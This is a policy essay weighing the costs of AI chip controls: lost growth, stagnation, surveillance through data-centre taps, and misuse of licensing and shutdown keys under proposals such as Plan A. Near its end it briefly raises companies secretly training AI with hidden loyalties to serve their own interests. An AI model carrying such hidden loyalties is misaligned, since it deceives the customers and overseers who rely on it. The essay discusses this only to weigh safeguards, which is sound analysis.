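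|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Higher prices | $7–22 billion a year | Calculated from Alexander's guess, taken as 3% | Cloud companies | Yes |
| AI chips | Inspectors | Under $2 billion a year | Calculated from nuclear inspections | Governments or data centres | Yes |
| Halt to production | Nvidia's lost profit | Up to $260 billion a year | Calculated from its accounts | Shareholders | Only if factories and customers remain |
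| Halt to production | Fall in share prices | About $10 trillion | Calculated from an assumed fall | Shareholders, pension savers | Partly, if investors expect growth to resume |
| Dismantling | Buying the chips | $130–880 billion | Calculated from chip prices | Taxpayers | No |
| All devices | Early replacement | About $1 trillion | Calculated from an assumed price | Owners | No |
| All devices | One-day failure | Up to $320 billion | Calculated from world output | Everyone | Yes, once the locks are off |
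| All devices | Developer fees | About $18 billion a year | Calculated from Apple's fee | Programmers | Yes, but some projects would have died |

### What supporters set against the bill

A few of the claimed benefits have nothing to do with superintelligence. *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (Burns, 2024) argues that limiting chips' computing power could save energy, reduce costs and let new companies into the market. Burns gives no estimate, and the energy claim is doubtful. He notes that packing transistors more tightly has made chips more efficient, and he cites a study in which the work done per unit of electricity doubled every 2.3 years between 2008 and 2023. At that rate, after a five-year freeze, chips would use about 4.5 times as much electricity for the same work as they would have if progress had continued, so the freeze would save energy only if people did much less computing.

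Most supporters rely on a far larger benefit, a lower risk of extinction. They say that if AI might kill everyone, any finite cost is small by comparison. American regulators value a life at around $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Even at only $1 million each, 8 billion lives would be worth $8,000 trillion. By this rough estimate, a halt that cost the world $10 trillion would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 800, without counting anyone not yet born.

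But people disagree about the chance. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi says the strongest and loudest objection to the plan is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should pay much to delay it. He doesn't share this objection, but he quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the plan so implausible that he didn't know where to start. Lee saw an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence means near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't.

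How much someone should be willing to pay for controls depends on how likely they think extinction is. If they expect controls to halve the risk, someone who puts it at 10 per cent should be willing to pay up to $400 trillion, while someone who puts it at one in 100,000 should pay no more than $40 billion. The second person might accept registers and inspectors for data centres, but would reject a halt to chip production.

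Both of them also need to know whether the controls would work. A 10 per cent risk doesn't justify the controls if smugglers or better algorithms would defeat them, or if a failed pause would end in a faster race. Taken literally, the argument from extinction would also justify any restriction that reduced the risk even slightly, including a lock on every laptop or a return to the computers of 1985. MIRI's draft would leave home computers alone.

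## Would it lead to lasting stagnation?

Controls on AI chips alone would probably not cause lasting stagnation, although they could prevent a great deal of growth if advanced AI does what its developers expect. Warnings of stagnation often mix three claims that need separate evidence: that growth would be slower without advanced AI, that it would be slower without ever-cheaper computing, and that society would lose the ability to resume progress.

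### Growth without advanced AI

Economists' estimates of how much AI will raise GDP range from about 1 per cent over a decade to explosive growth. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6 per cent by value, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent. That gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 per cent. Extra investment would bring the total rise in GDP to between 0.93 and 1.16 per cent, or up to 1.56 per cent in an investment boom, according to figures quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

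Other economists using similar methods estimate much larger gains. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* That comes to about 7 per cent over ten years, the same as Goldman Sachs's estimate for GDP. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used newer data on how much time AI saves at work and estimated a gain of about 20 per cent over a decade. It also estimated that ten times as much training compute cuts the time a task takes by about 6 per cent, but that result is not statistically significant.

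Some of these gains would still be possible under a halt. Many of the gains would come from businesses learning to use AI that already exists, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave existing models running.

Much larger estimates come from models in which AI also does research. More output pays for more research, research produces better machines, and the machines take over more of the work, including the research. In a model of this loop by Jones and Tonetti of Stanford, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model stops describing a real economy by that date.

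*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) puts the gulf between the two camps down largely to "weak links", the tasks that hold up everything else. Suppose AI did a share *s* of the economy's work infinitely well. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. At that value, if AI took over half of all paid labour, worth a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the remaining work would go no faster. If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple. We can't determine from past data what σ would be in an economy where machines did most of the thinking.

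*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the personal blog Bayesian Investor, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 because it forecasts earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do. The possibility has some academic support, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided automation spreads fast enough.

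The cost of a halt could be small or enormous. If advanced AI would have raised growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, a ten-year delay would leave incomes at the end of the decade 53 per cent lower than without the delay. On Acemoglu's figures, the loss would be about 1 per cent. Even the larger loss need not last, since the boom could begin when the delay ended. But people who died during the delay would have missed the boom and any medical advances. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health could matter more than the extra output.

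### Growth without ever-cheaper computing

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that saw the arrival of electrification, cars, antibiotics and the internet. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that people now have around 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. This could mean that cheap computing matters little for growth, but growth might also have slowed without it. The blog Conversable Economist, written by the editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, raises the possibility that the economy needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent.

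More direct evidence suggests that computing mattered a good deal. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites research attributing more than a third of all American productivity improvement since 1974 to information technology. Information technology includes software and networks, so faster chips account for only part of that share.

Thompson and colleagues also collected records of computing power and performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in these fields, and that steady progress required exponentially more of it. Each tenfold increase in computing power, for example, made three-day weather forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate.

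This makes such fields sensitive to a freeze on chips. If the price of computing falls 30 per cent a year, the rate Alexander cites, a weather service with a fixed budget can afford ten times as much computing after about six and a half years. If the price fell only 10 per cent a year, the same increase would take nearly 22 years. However, the researchers chose fields that rely heavily on computing, and most of the economy relies on it less. Better methods can also substitute for more computing. Some recent AI weather models produce forecasts with far less computing than the older physics programs, although developers need AI chips to train them.

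Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of productivity growth between then and 2023 would have been lost. This covers all automation, including tractors and factory robots as well as computers. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses had automated and when, a method Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". With other values of σ, the loss ranges from 57 per cent to 134 per cent, where a loss above 100 per cent means that productivity would have fallen. A freeze on chips would be much milder than a freeze on automation, because businesses could go on finding new uses for the computers they had.

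A small loss of growth adds up if it lasts. Suppose a freeze on chips reduced growth from 2 per cent a year to 1.5 per cent. After 50 years:

1.015^50 ÷ 1.02^50 ≈ 2.11 ÷ 2.69 ≈ 0.78

After 50 years of the freeze, income would be about 22 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. People would still be more than twice as rich as at the start, but they would have to wait another 16 or 17 years to reach the income they would already have had without the freeze. If the freeze lasted only ten years, income would be about 5 per cent lower, and the economy would be roughly two and a half years behind.

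The half-point loss is an assumption. A third of 2 per cent growth is slightly more than half a point, but losing that much would mean losing everything information technology contributes, including new software for old machines. Half a point is therefore probably a high estimate for a freeze on chips alone, though it would be too low for a plan that took existing computers away.

### Could society lose the ability to resume progress?

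The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in the same category as extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity with early extinction or with the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Humanity stagnates permanently, in his sense, if it survives but never comes close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. This could happen if civilisation collapses and never recovers, collapses repeatedly, or stops advancing. A permanent worldwide ban on computing could cause the last of these. People might live comfortably for thousands of years under such a ban, but Bostrom would still count the stagnation as a catastrophe because humanity would have lost a much better future.

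A temporary delay is very different from lasting stagnation. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) replies that this assumes, among other things, that replacing everyone now alive with other people would be no great loss. (He is not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's treaty.) Anyone who gives special weight to people alive today has more reason to worry about delay, because those people would miss the benefits.

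Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, thinks fear could cause permanent stagnation. In interviews and lectures in 2025, he argued that constant talk of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons or climate change could lead people to accept a world government that promised safety and stopped science. He believes progress outside computing has been slow since about 1970, and sees few technologies besides AI that might end the slowdown.

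Thiel describes how stagnation might happen but gives little reason to think it likely. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than 60 years without becoming a world government. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander calls it silly to worry about a world dictatorship here, because the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign them or that they don't work.

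Alexander was much more worried about a future in which nobody ever built advanced AI. He expected it to be "short and grim", most likely ending with an artificial disease that killed everyone. If that didn't happen, he feared economic stagnation, authoritarian politics and falling birth rates. He thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that AI would destroy the world, and a more than 50 per cent chance that, without AI, people would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a century.

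These two percentages are hard to compare because extinction is permanent, while a country can recover from an economic collapse like Venezuela's. The philosopher Toby Ord, who also worries about artificial diseases, estimated about a one in 30 chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Alexander also expected the dangers he described to take a few generations to reach a crisis, and he supported short, carefully designed pauses. Plan A's ten-year delay fits that view fairly well.

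Sam Altman of OpenAI has put the choice more starkly, saying that people must either make advanced AI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit". Ord puts the risk from asteroids at about one in a million per century. Altman presumably meant the asteroid to stand for every danger that better technology might prevent, but not all of those dangers require superintelligence to prevent. Astronomers already track large asteroids, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

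### Would a pause ever end?

Barnett argues that even a pause meant to be short could last indefinitely. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that governments would restrict advanced AI, with no fixed end date, for more than ten years after it would otherwise have arrived. If regulators demanded proof that a new system was safe, it might be decades before anyone could provide it. The overhang would also make restarting look more dangerous every year, and people who feared for their jobs would want to keep the ban. Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023.

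Barnett also objects to the lost wealth and cures, and to the harsh government he thinks a very long ban would need. He doesn't find it particularly plausible that, over centuries, people might come to see a lack of progress as natural and desirable. His own argument gives a reason to doubt that a ban would last for ever, because he expects any country that broke it to become immensely rich, and a stronger temptation to break a ban makes it less likely to last.

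Supporters of a pause reply that governments can lift it. Scientists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules within a few years. The US government stopped funding certain research on making viruses more dangerous in 2014 and allowed it again in 2017. David Manheim, who debated Barnett, says that most supporters want to hold back only systems that nobody has shown to be safe, while research continues. A treaty could also expire unless its members voted to renew it, so supporters of the ban would have to make the case for continuing it. MIRI's draft instead keeps its restrictions until researchers have a long record of solving safety problems, which makes Barnett's worry about proof more serious.

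Whole societies have given up technologies before. Gwern mentions the Ming dynasty, which ended China's great sea expeditions in the 15th century, and the Tokugawa shoguns, who suppressed firearms in Japan. Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. Under a worldwide ban, there would be no outsiders to force a change, although governments would still compete with each other.

### Lessons from nuclear power and cloning

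Restrictions on one technology have rarely stopped progress in others. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply about 56 per cent of American electricity by 2000. Stricter regulation, rising costs and weaker demand ended most construction, and the share has stayed at around 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Even so, American income per person has more than doubled since 1973. Many countries ban reproductive human cloning, and medicine has continued to advance.

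These cases show that a society can abandon a promising technology without collapsing, but they are less helpful for estimating how much it would lose by abandoning advanced AI. Power companies could burn coal and gas instead of uranium, though this caused considerable pollution, and hardly any business needed human cloning. If AI could do most research and office work, the only substitute would be people, whose numbers are much harder to increase. Almost every other industry also uses computers, so a limit on all computing would slow the industries that are supposed to keep growing.

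Nuclear power also shows that an industry's skills can weaken during a long break without disappearing. When American companies began building two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2013, few of their engineers and suppliers had experience of such work. The reactors opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Chip factories might be harder to revive, because they depend on thousands of specialised suppliers.

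### Weighing growth against extinction

Charles Jones, the economist who also worked on the automation model with Tonetti, has tried to calculate how much risk is worth taking for faster growth. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as:

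yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

The model measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about $250,000 for an American today, or roughly six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1 per cent risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten.

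They would reach that point after 40 years if utility is logarithmic, a common assumption under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich that person already is. By then, consumption would have risen 55-fold, and they would have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, extra money soon matters much less. Under a standard version of that assumption, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent.

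If the yearly risk doubled to 2 per cent, its cost would be 12 per cent of consumption. That is more than the gain, so in the model society should never start using AI. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", which means a government can't use the model to decide whether to halt AI.

Longer lives affect how much extinction risk is worth accepting more than extra wealth does. In a second version of the model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and if society refuses AI, ordinary growth continues at 2 per cent a year. If wellbeing has a ceiling, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for 10 per cent growth alone. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29 per cent. Someone who expected the world without AI to decline, as Alexander did in 2023, would accept even more risk.

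Neither version accounts for the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses. After he corrected an error in his code in 2025, the results supported a pause in some cases. Jones has since added a reason for caution. Weak links delay the benefits of AI, because all the slow tasks have to speed up, but an attacker may need to break only one link, such as the financial system, to cause great harm.

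### What each degree of control would put at risk

Registering data centres and tracking AI chips would have little effect on growth by themselves, because nobody would have to stop anything. Licence locks could prevent some or all of the growth from advanced AI, depending on how many licences the authority refused. Phones, laptops and ordinary servers would keep improving, so the estimates of the value of cheaper computing would hardly apply.

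Limits on chip production could slow ordinary computing too. Even a cap on AI chips alone would probably slow progress in phones and laptops, because AI customers help pay for each new generation of factories. Closing the most advanced factories would come much closer to the freeze in the compounding example. Rebuilding them would take a long time, but the textbooks, older factories and most of the world's engineers would remain.

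A lock on every device would threaten growth even if chips kept getting faster, because people would need permission to try new software. Tim Berners-Lee wrote the first web browser in 1990 at a physics laboratory, before anyone could have shown an official what it was worth. Such a lock also makes permanent stagnation easier to imagine than any of the data-centre controls do, because researchers who thought the ban was no longer necessary would need the licensing authority's approval to run the experiments that might prove them right.

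## Would it need mass surveillance, and who would hold the switch?

Controls on AI data centres would not require governments to watch ordinary people's computers, but some plans would let governments see much of what people do with AI. A ban that had to last several decades might need much more surveillance. Any scheme with a remote off switch would also give whoever controls it a power they could use for other purposes.

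### From cheaper chips to a police state

Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, who both took part in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, argued that a long ban would end in mass surveillance. Put together, their reasoning goes like this:

1. Computing keeps getting cheaper. Barnett says its price has halved every two to three years since 1945. On Belrose's figures, a pause that ignored hardware would face chips offering 16 times as much computing per dollar after ten years, and 256 times as much after twenty.
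2. More people can therefore afford to train a dangerous AI. Barnett takes the human brain as a guide and suggests that 10^24 operations might eventually be enough for human-level AI. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. At his rate it would cost $1,000 after 20 to 30 years.
3. Better algorithms speed this up, and they come largely from small experiments and papers that anyone can read online. To stop them, governments would have to police what people normally regard as free speech.
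4. Each country has a strong reason to break the ban. Barnett compares the problem to tax havens, which survive because they profit from low taxes that other governments would like to abolish. Belrose adds that researchers would move to countries outside the ban, or stay at home and secretly rent computers there.
5. A ban lasting more than a few decades would therefore need a world authority that could overrule every government and watch anyone with a computer. Barnett calls this a global police state.

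Barnett admits that his conclusion is uncertain, and he would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. But he doubts that the damage would end when the ban did, and points out that eastern Germans still vote differently from western Germans decades after reunification. Belrose counts permanent world tyranny as an existential risk in its own right.

The weakest step is the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. Barnett imagines a ban that makes computers about ten times more expensive, and says a decade of progress might cancel the increase. But that progress depends on a few factories, and a ban could cover them too. Belrose expected governments to leave hardware alone because so many industries need it, and most proposals in 2023 did. Since then, MIRI has drafted a treaty that could cap chip production, and others have proposed closing the factories.

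The point about algorithms is harder to answer. Even if no one made another chip, better methods would make the billions of existing computers more capable, which is why MIRI would restrict research. Democracies have controlled a field of research before without becoming police states. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. But in 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, and gave up after a newspaper published similar information. Building a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, while someone with a new algorithm might need only a computer they already own.

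How much surveillance a ban needs also depends on how many violations the world could survive. Governments forbid people to keep images of child abuse on their computers, and enforce the law with tip-offs, undercover officers and search warrants. They don't inspect every machine, and they miss many offenders. If one missed offender could kill everyone, this policing would not be enough. Someone who expects a home-made AI to do serious but limited harm can accept ordinary policing and has no reason to want Barnett's police state.

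### A camera round every neck

Nick Bostrom describes an extreme form of surveillance in his 2019 essay "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and worries that one ball may be a technology that destroys any civilisation that discovers it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass, a few murderous people could destroy cities, and governments would have to stop every one of them in advance.

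In Bostrom's example of how mass surveillance might work, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and it is illegal to take it off. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and software interprets the pictures and sound as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone.

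Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 a year per person, governments could watch everyone for less than 1 per cent of world output. For today's 8.2 billion people, that is $1.15 trillion a year. He suggests the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

Bostrom was asking what could protect people in such a world, and he also discusses the danger of tyranny. His scheme covers any cheap means of mass destruction, and Barnett borrowed it to show what a permanent AI ban might involve. It doesn't fit AI especially well, because a camera might catch someone mixing chemicals, but a person training an AI model looks much like a person writing an email. Locks and records inside the computer would reveal far more, so a universal ban would probably look more like North Korea's tablets than like Bostrom's tags. Watching 8 billion video feeds would also take a great deal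 of AI, which the authority would have to allow itself while denying it to everyone else.

### Factories, pharmacies and patients

Some critics called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia", although it has no tags and no inspections of homes. Scott Alexander replied to them in Astral Codex Ten with his comparison with Xanax. Pharmacies that sell addictive medicines accept inspections and enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can open. Alexander sees no sign that this has made the country less free.

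He distinguishes the direct burden of a rule from the burden of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine deprives people of cocaine, but enforcing it has also brought unannounced police raids, street searches and sniffer dogs at airports. He expects chip rules to avoid such side effects because there are few chip factories and big companies own them.

That is a good argument for data-centre controls, but it would not extend to universal ones, as the cocaine example shows. Police search homes and cars for cocaine because many people want it and it is easy to hide. A ban on unlocked graphics cards would create the same problem.

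The comparison with medicines is less reassuring about users. The pharmacy database lists patients by name, and American drug agents have demanded records from such databases without a warrant. In an AI scheme, users of AI models would be in the patients' position, and their records would contain far more than the name of a drug.

Alexander also says that much of the feared surveillance already exists. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, he writes, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen employees had debated months earlier whether to tell the police about the killer's chats. Its managers decided against it. AI chats are already less private than many users assume. But someone who dislikes OpenAI's rules today can run an open-weight model at home, and Plan A would gradually make that option worse.

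### Reading what people ask AI

In July 2026, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* set out the strongest privacy case against Plan A. Inspectors would fit data centres with optical taps, which copy the light in the cables. Nearly all AI would run in those data centres, and companies could not release new open-weight models. The AI Futures Project expects people to rely on AI for most of what they do, from running a business to planning an election campaign. If so, the critic argues, governments could read almost everything that matters. He asks whether readers would give a government physical access to every file on their computers.

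Plan A does protect some use through "zero data retention", which means that the company does not store a user's questions or the answers. According to the critic, the plan sets three worldwide limits, measured in H100-equivalents:

| Limit | What companies may do | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Run AI for consumers and store nothing | One millionth |
| 100 million | Run AI with "probabilistic" zero retention, presumably storing a random sample | 0.1 per cent |
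| 100 billion | Run AI with no promise to delete anything | 99.9 per cent |

The smallest limit, 100,000 chips, is about half a per cent of the AI chips that exist today. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, a reasonable guess for a medium-sized model, they could give everyone on Earth about 750 words a day. That allowance would grow as models became more efficient, but it would still be a tiny part of an economy that ran on AI.

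The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, from the AI Futures Project, also sorts AI use by danger. Ordinary work, such as chatting or help with medicine, law and architecture, could go unrecorded, but only on models less capable than the best. Companies would have to record any use of AI to build robots or chipmaking equipment, or for research that could help someone engineer a pandemic. AI that does AI research would have to stay inside guarded research centres. Guards would carry all the high-risk records, and records of some ordinary conversations, to these centres for safety researchers to study.

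The plan limits unrecorded use because inspectors can't check it afterwards. To confirm that a chip was answering questions and not training a secret model, they need to rerun some of its work, which requires a record of the questions. At 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. A government that secretly took over the whole allowance for unrecorded use could therefore train a model on the scale of Grok-3 within several months.

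The critic also complains that nothing enforces the privacy rules. A country that broke the limits on training would risk losing its data centres, but one that kept conversations it had promised to delete would face no penalty.

Replying under the post, the AI Futures Project argued that surveillance would be worse under the likely alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. It also conceded that Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with a much larger share of unrecorded use. If the plan can work with looser limits, its supporters need a better reason for proposing such tight ones.

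Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who used to work for the British government, complained that network taps would give the state tools for repression. The project replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the US government can already see into any data centre it likes, and that taps would spread power by letting the public and other countries see what only Washington can see now.

This is convincing for the code that companies use to train AI, which Plan A would publish, but much less so for private conversations, which nobody proposes to publish. A reader commenting on the critical post pointed out that the government can now demand stored conversations when it has good reason to suspect a crime. A tap would let it take them without asking. There is a precedent. In 2006, a retired AT&T technician, Mark Klein, revealed that the company had installed optical splitters in San Francisco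 that copied internet traffic for the National Security Agency. Two years later, Congress gave phone companies legal immunity for helping with such surveillance.

Engineers are trying to design taps that reveal less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway on the cables that would work with hashes of the traffic (the short fingerprints used in attestation), while a separate facility would check whether the work was permitted. The gateway would also remove any signals hidden in the timing of messages. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors, because the light-splitters are passive and the two sides would jointly generate any random numbers needed. Building a demonstration device should cost about as much as employing a small team.

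A working draft from MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, would have inspectors check random samples in rooms with no network connection. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers could run the checks without exposing the data.

Random sampling could protect most people's privacy very well. If inspectors checked one conversation in a million, someone who had ten conversations a day for 50 years would have about a one in six chance of ever having one checked. This works for finding out which model a data centre is running, but not for catching an individual who asks about viruses. MIRI's draft lists blocking forbidden uses as a possible goal, which would require a person or a program to examine what people ask. Both tasks would use much the same equipment, so users would have to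 trust that nobody had changed its settings.

### The freedom to run your own model

An open-weight model is the surest protection against this kind of monitoring, because its owner can run it without sending anything to a data centre. Under Plan A, people could keep the models they already had, but those models would fall further behind every year.

The critic thinks losing open-weight models would affect more than a few enthusiasts. Medium-sized companies can run them on their own servers, and consumers can buy access from small firms that specialise in privacy. He compares the models to strong encryption, which helps even people who never use it. When many people encrypt their messages, the police can't treat encryption as a sign of guilt, and anyone who becomes a target can start using it.

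He also admits that open-weight models probably won't last long even without Plan A, because governments will ban them. One of his readers expected terrorists to use them to engineer pandemics. A member of the AI Futures Project agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

Plan A offers open algorithms instead of open models, by requiring companies to publish their research. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. Someone who distrusted American companies could use a European one. One reader expected companies to compete on privacy, since they couldn't compete on model capability.

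Alexander is less optimistic. A government could ban open-weight models and then never make companies publish their algorithms. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and he says foreign companies always obey such orders from the United States. Krier objects that the project describes its plan as close to "Mandate Open Source" while banning open weights. He has a point, because a published algorithm is useful mainly to companies with thousands of chips, while anyone with a good computer can use a published model.

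### Who could misuse the keys?

A government could use the licensing system against its opponents. If each data centre needs its own licence, officials can refuse one to a newspaper, a university or a businessman who funds the opposition. Buterin's shared weekly signature would prevent this, because it can only be withheld from everyone at once. Vipra warns of "function creep", in which a tool spreads beyond its original purpose. For example, police forces may buy facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance.

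Internet shutdowns give some idea of how often governments would use such a switch. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, elections or fighting. In 2011 the Egyptian government cut off internet access for almost the whole country for five days during an uprising. People could still film the police with their phones, but they might not have been able to if the government could also have locked the phones.

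States could also use the keys against each other, either openly, as in Plan A's mutual shutdown, or in secret. Vipra points out that if the United States imposed locks on everyone's chips, other countries could not be sure that the Americans had not kept some unlocked chips for themselves or built in a back door. Governments have been deceived this way before. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and they read many of the messages. Because of this risk, FlexHEG's designers want a public design that each government can check.

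A chip maker with control of the licences could slow down a competitor, or learn how much computing it was using. Google, for instance, designs AI chips and rents them to companies whose models compete with its own. Vipra expects hardware controls to end up protecting commercial interests, much as DRM has tied customers to particular suppliers. Keeping the licensing key away from the manufacturer would not be enough to remove this power, because the manufacturer normally signs the chip's firmware as well and could change the lock by changing the firmware.

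A thief who stole the licensing key could issue permits for a secret training run. One who stole the firmware key could send out an update that stopped every chip that accepted it. Even large technology companies have lost keys like these. In 2022 hackers stole two of Nvidia's certificates for signing software and demanded that the company remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining. Criminals used the certificates to disguise malicious programs as Nvidia's. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations, including the US State Department, and Microsoft never established how they got the key.

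### Could the controls be worse than the danger?

David Schneider-Joseph thinks that strict controls on AI chips may well be more dangerous than the AI they are meant to stop. Whoever ran them would have great power, partly because the controls would have to be so severe and so much would depend on the chips. He is particularly worried about creating such a system while democracy is declining, since a leader could use it to stay in power permanently. The result could be "worse than no future at all", because it might include enormous suffering.

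Nate Soares has described a halt as taking bullets out of a gun pointed at humanity. Schneider-Joseph replies that strict controls would add bullets. For example, controls that cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent but added a 3 per cent risk of permanent dictatorship would be worthwhile only if such a dictatorship were less than about 1.7 times as bad as extinction. These figures are illustrative. Schneider-Joseph gives none, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either risk. His argument is strongest against remote shutdown and universal locks. He supports some export controls, as well as rules requiring chip sellers to identify their customers.

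A reader of the critical post made a more general objection. For any plan that deals with the danger from AI and spreads power widely, there is a nearly identical plan in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and they would always prefer that version. The reader's example was Plan A without the privacy rules. If the American and Chinese governments can agree to inspect each other's data centres, why would they also agree not to read their citizens' conversations?

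Taken literally, this argument is too broad. Generals in most countries could seize power, but many armies have obeyed civilians for generations. The people who carry out a plan are also divided, and judges, legislators and rival parties all stand to lose if one group takes all the power. The argument is much stronger where everyone with power gains from breaking a promise. China and the United States each have a strong reason to catch the other training a forbidden model, but neither has much reason to punish the other for spying on its own citizens.

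The reader thought only Plan S, the much longer halt, could avoid the problem. But that plan also has a similar version, in which governments destroy everyone else's AI chips and keep some for their armies. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments sharing control, some of them democratic, would be much better than one dictator.

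Supporters of Plan A also argue that doing nothing would concentrate power. Alexander expects one company to win an unregulated race. It might dominate AI as Google dominates search, but it would also collect most of the money that now goes to workers. Labour income is about half of world output, so even a tenth of labour income would be about $6 trillion a year. At some point the government would step in, and might merge with the company or seize it. A few companies could also secretly train their AI to serve the companies' interests, and customers would have no way to find out.

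Krier replies that states have committed most of the worst abuses in history, and that moving power from companies to states would not solve the problem. He complains that Plan A's monitoring would detect countries that broke the deal but not governments that abused it.

The two sides differ mainly in what they expect from AI. People who expect superintelligence within a few years have good reason to fear the race to build it more than a government with an off switch, because a company with a superintelligence might not need an army to take power. Those who expect AI to remain an ordinary, if profitable, technology should be more afraid of the government, since they can rely on competition law to deal with AI companies.

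### Safeguards and their record

Open algorithms are Plan A's main safeguard against abuse. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls them the plan's "beating heart". Companies would record how they trained each model, and outsiders could look for hidden loyalties or test whether a regulator had been fair. The AI Futures Project admits that this safeguard would fail if the American and Chinese governments conspired to keep secrets. Openness would also help anyone running a hidden project. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, compared with 14 per cent if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites.

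No country has made a whole industry publish its research as it goes along. The closest precedent may be an American antitrust settlement of 1956, which made AT&T license almost 8,000 existing patents for free. Economists later found that this increased innovation by other companies, especially small, young ones. But a company needs chips to use a published algorithm, so publishing research does little to restrain whoever can switch the chips off.

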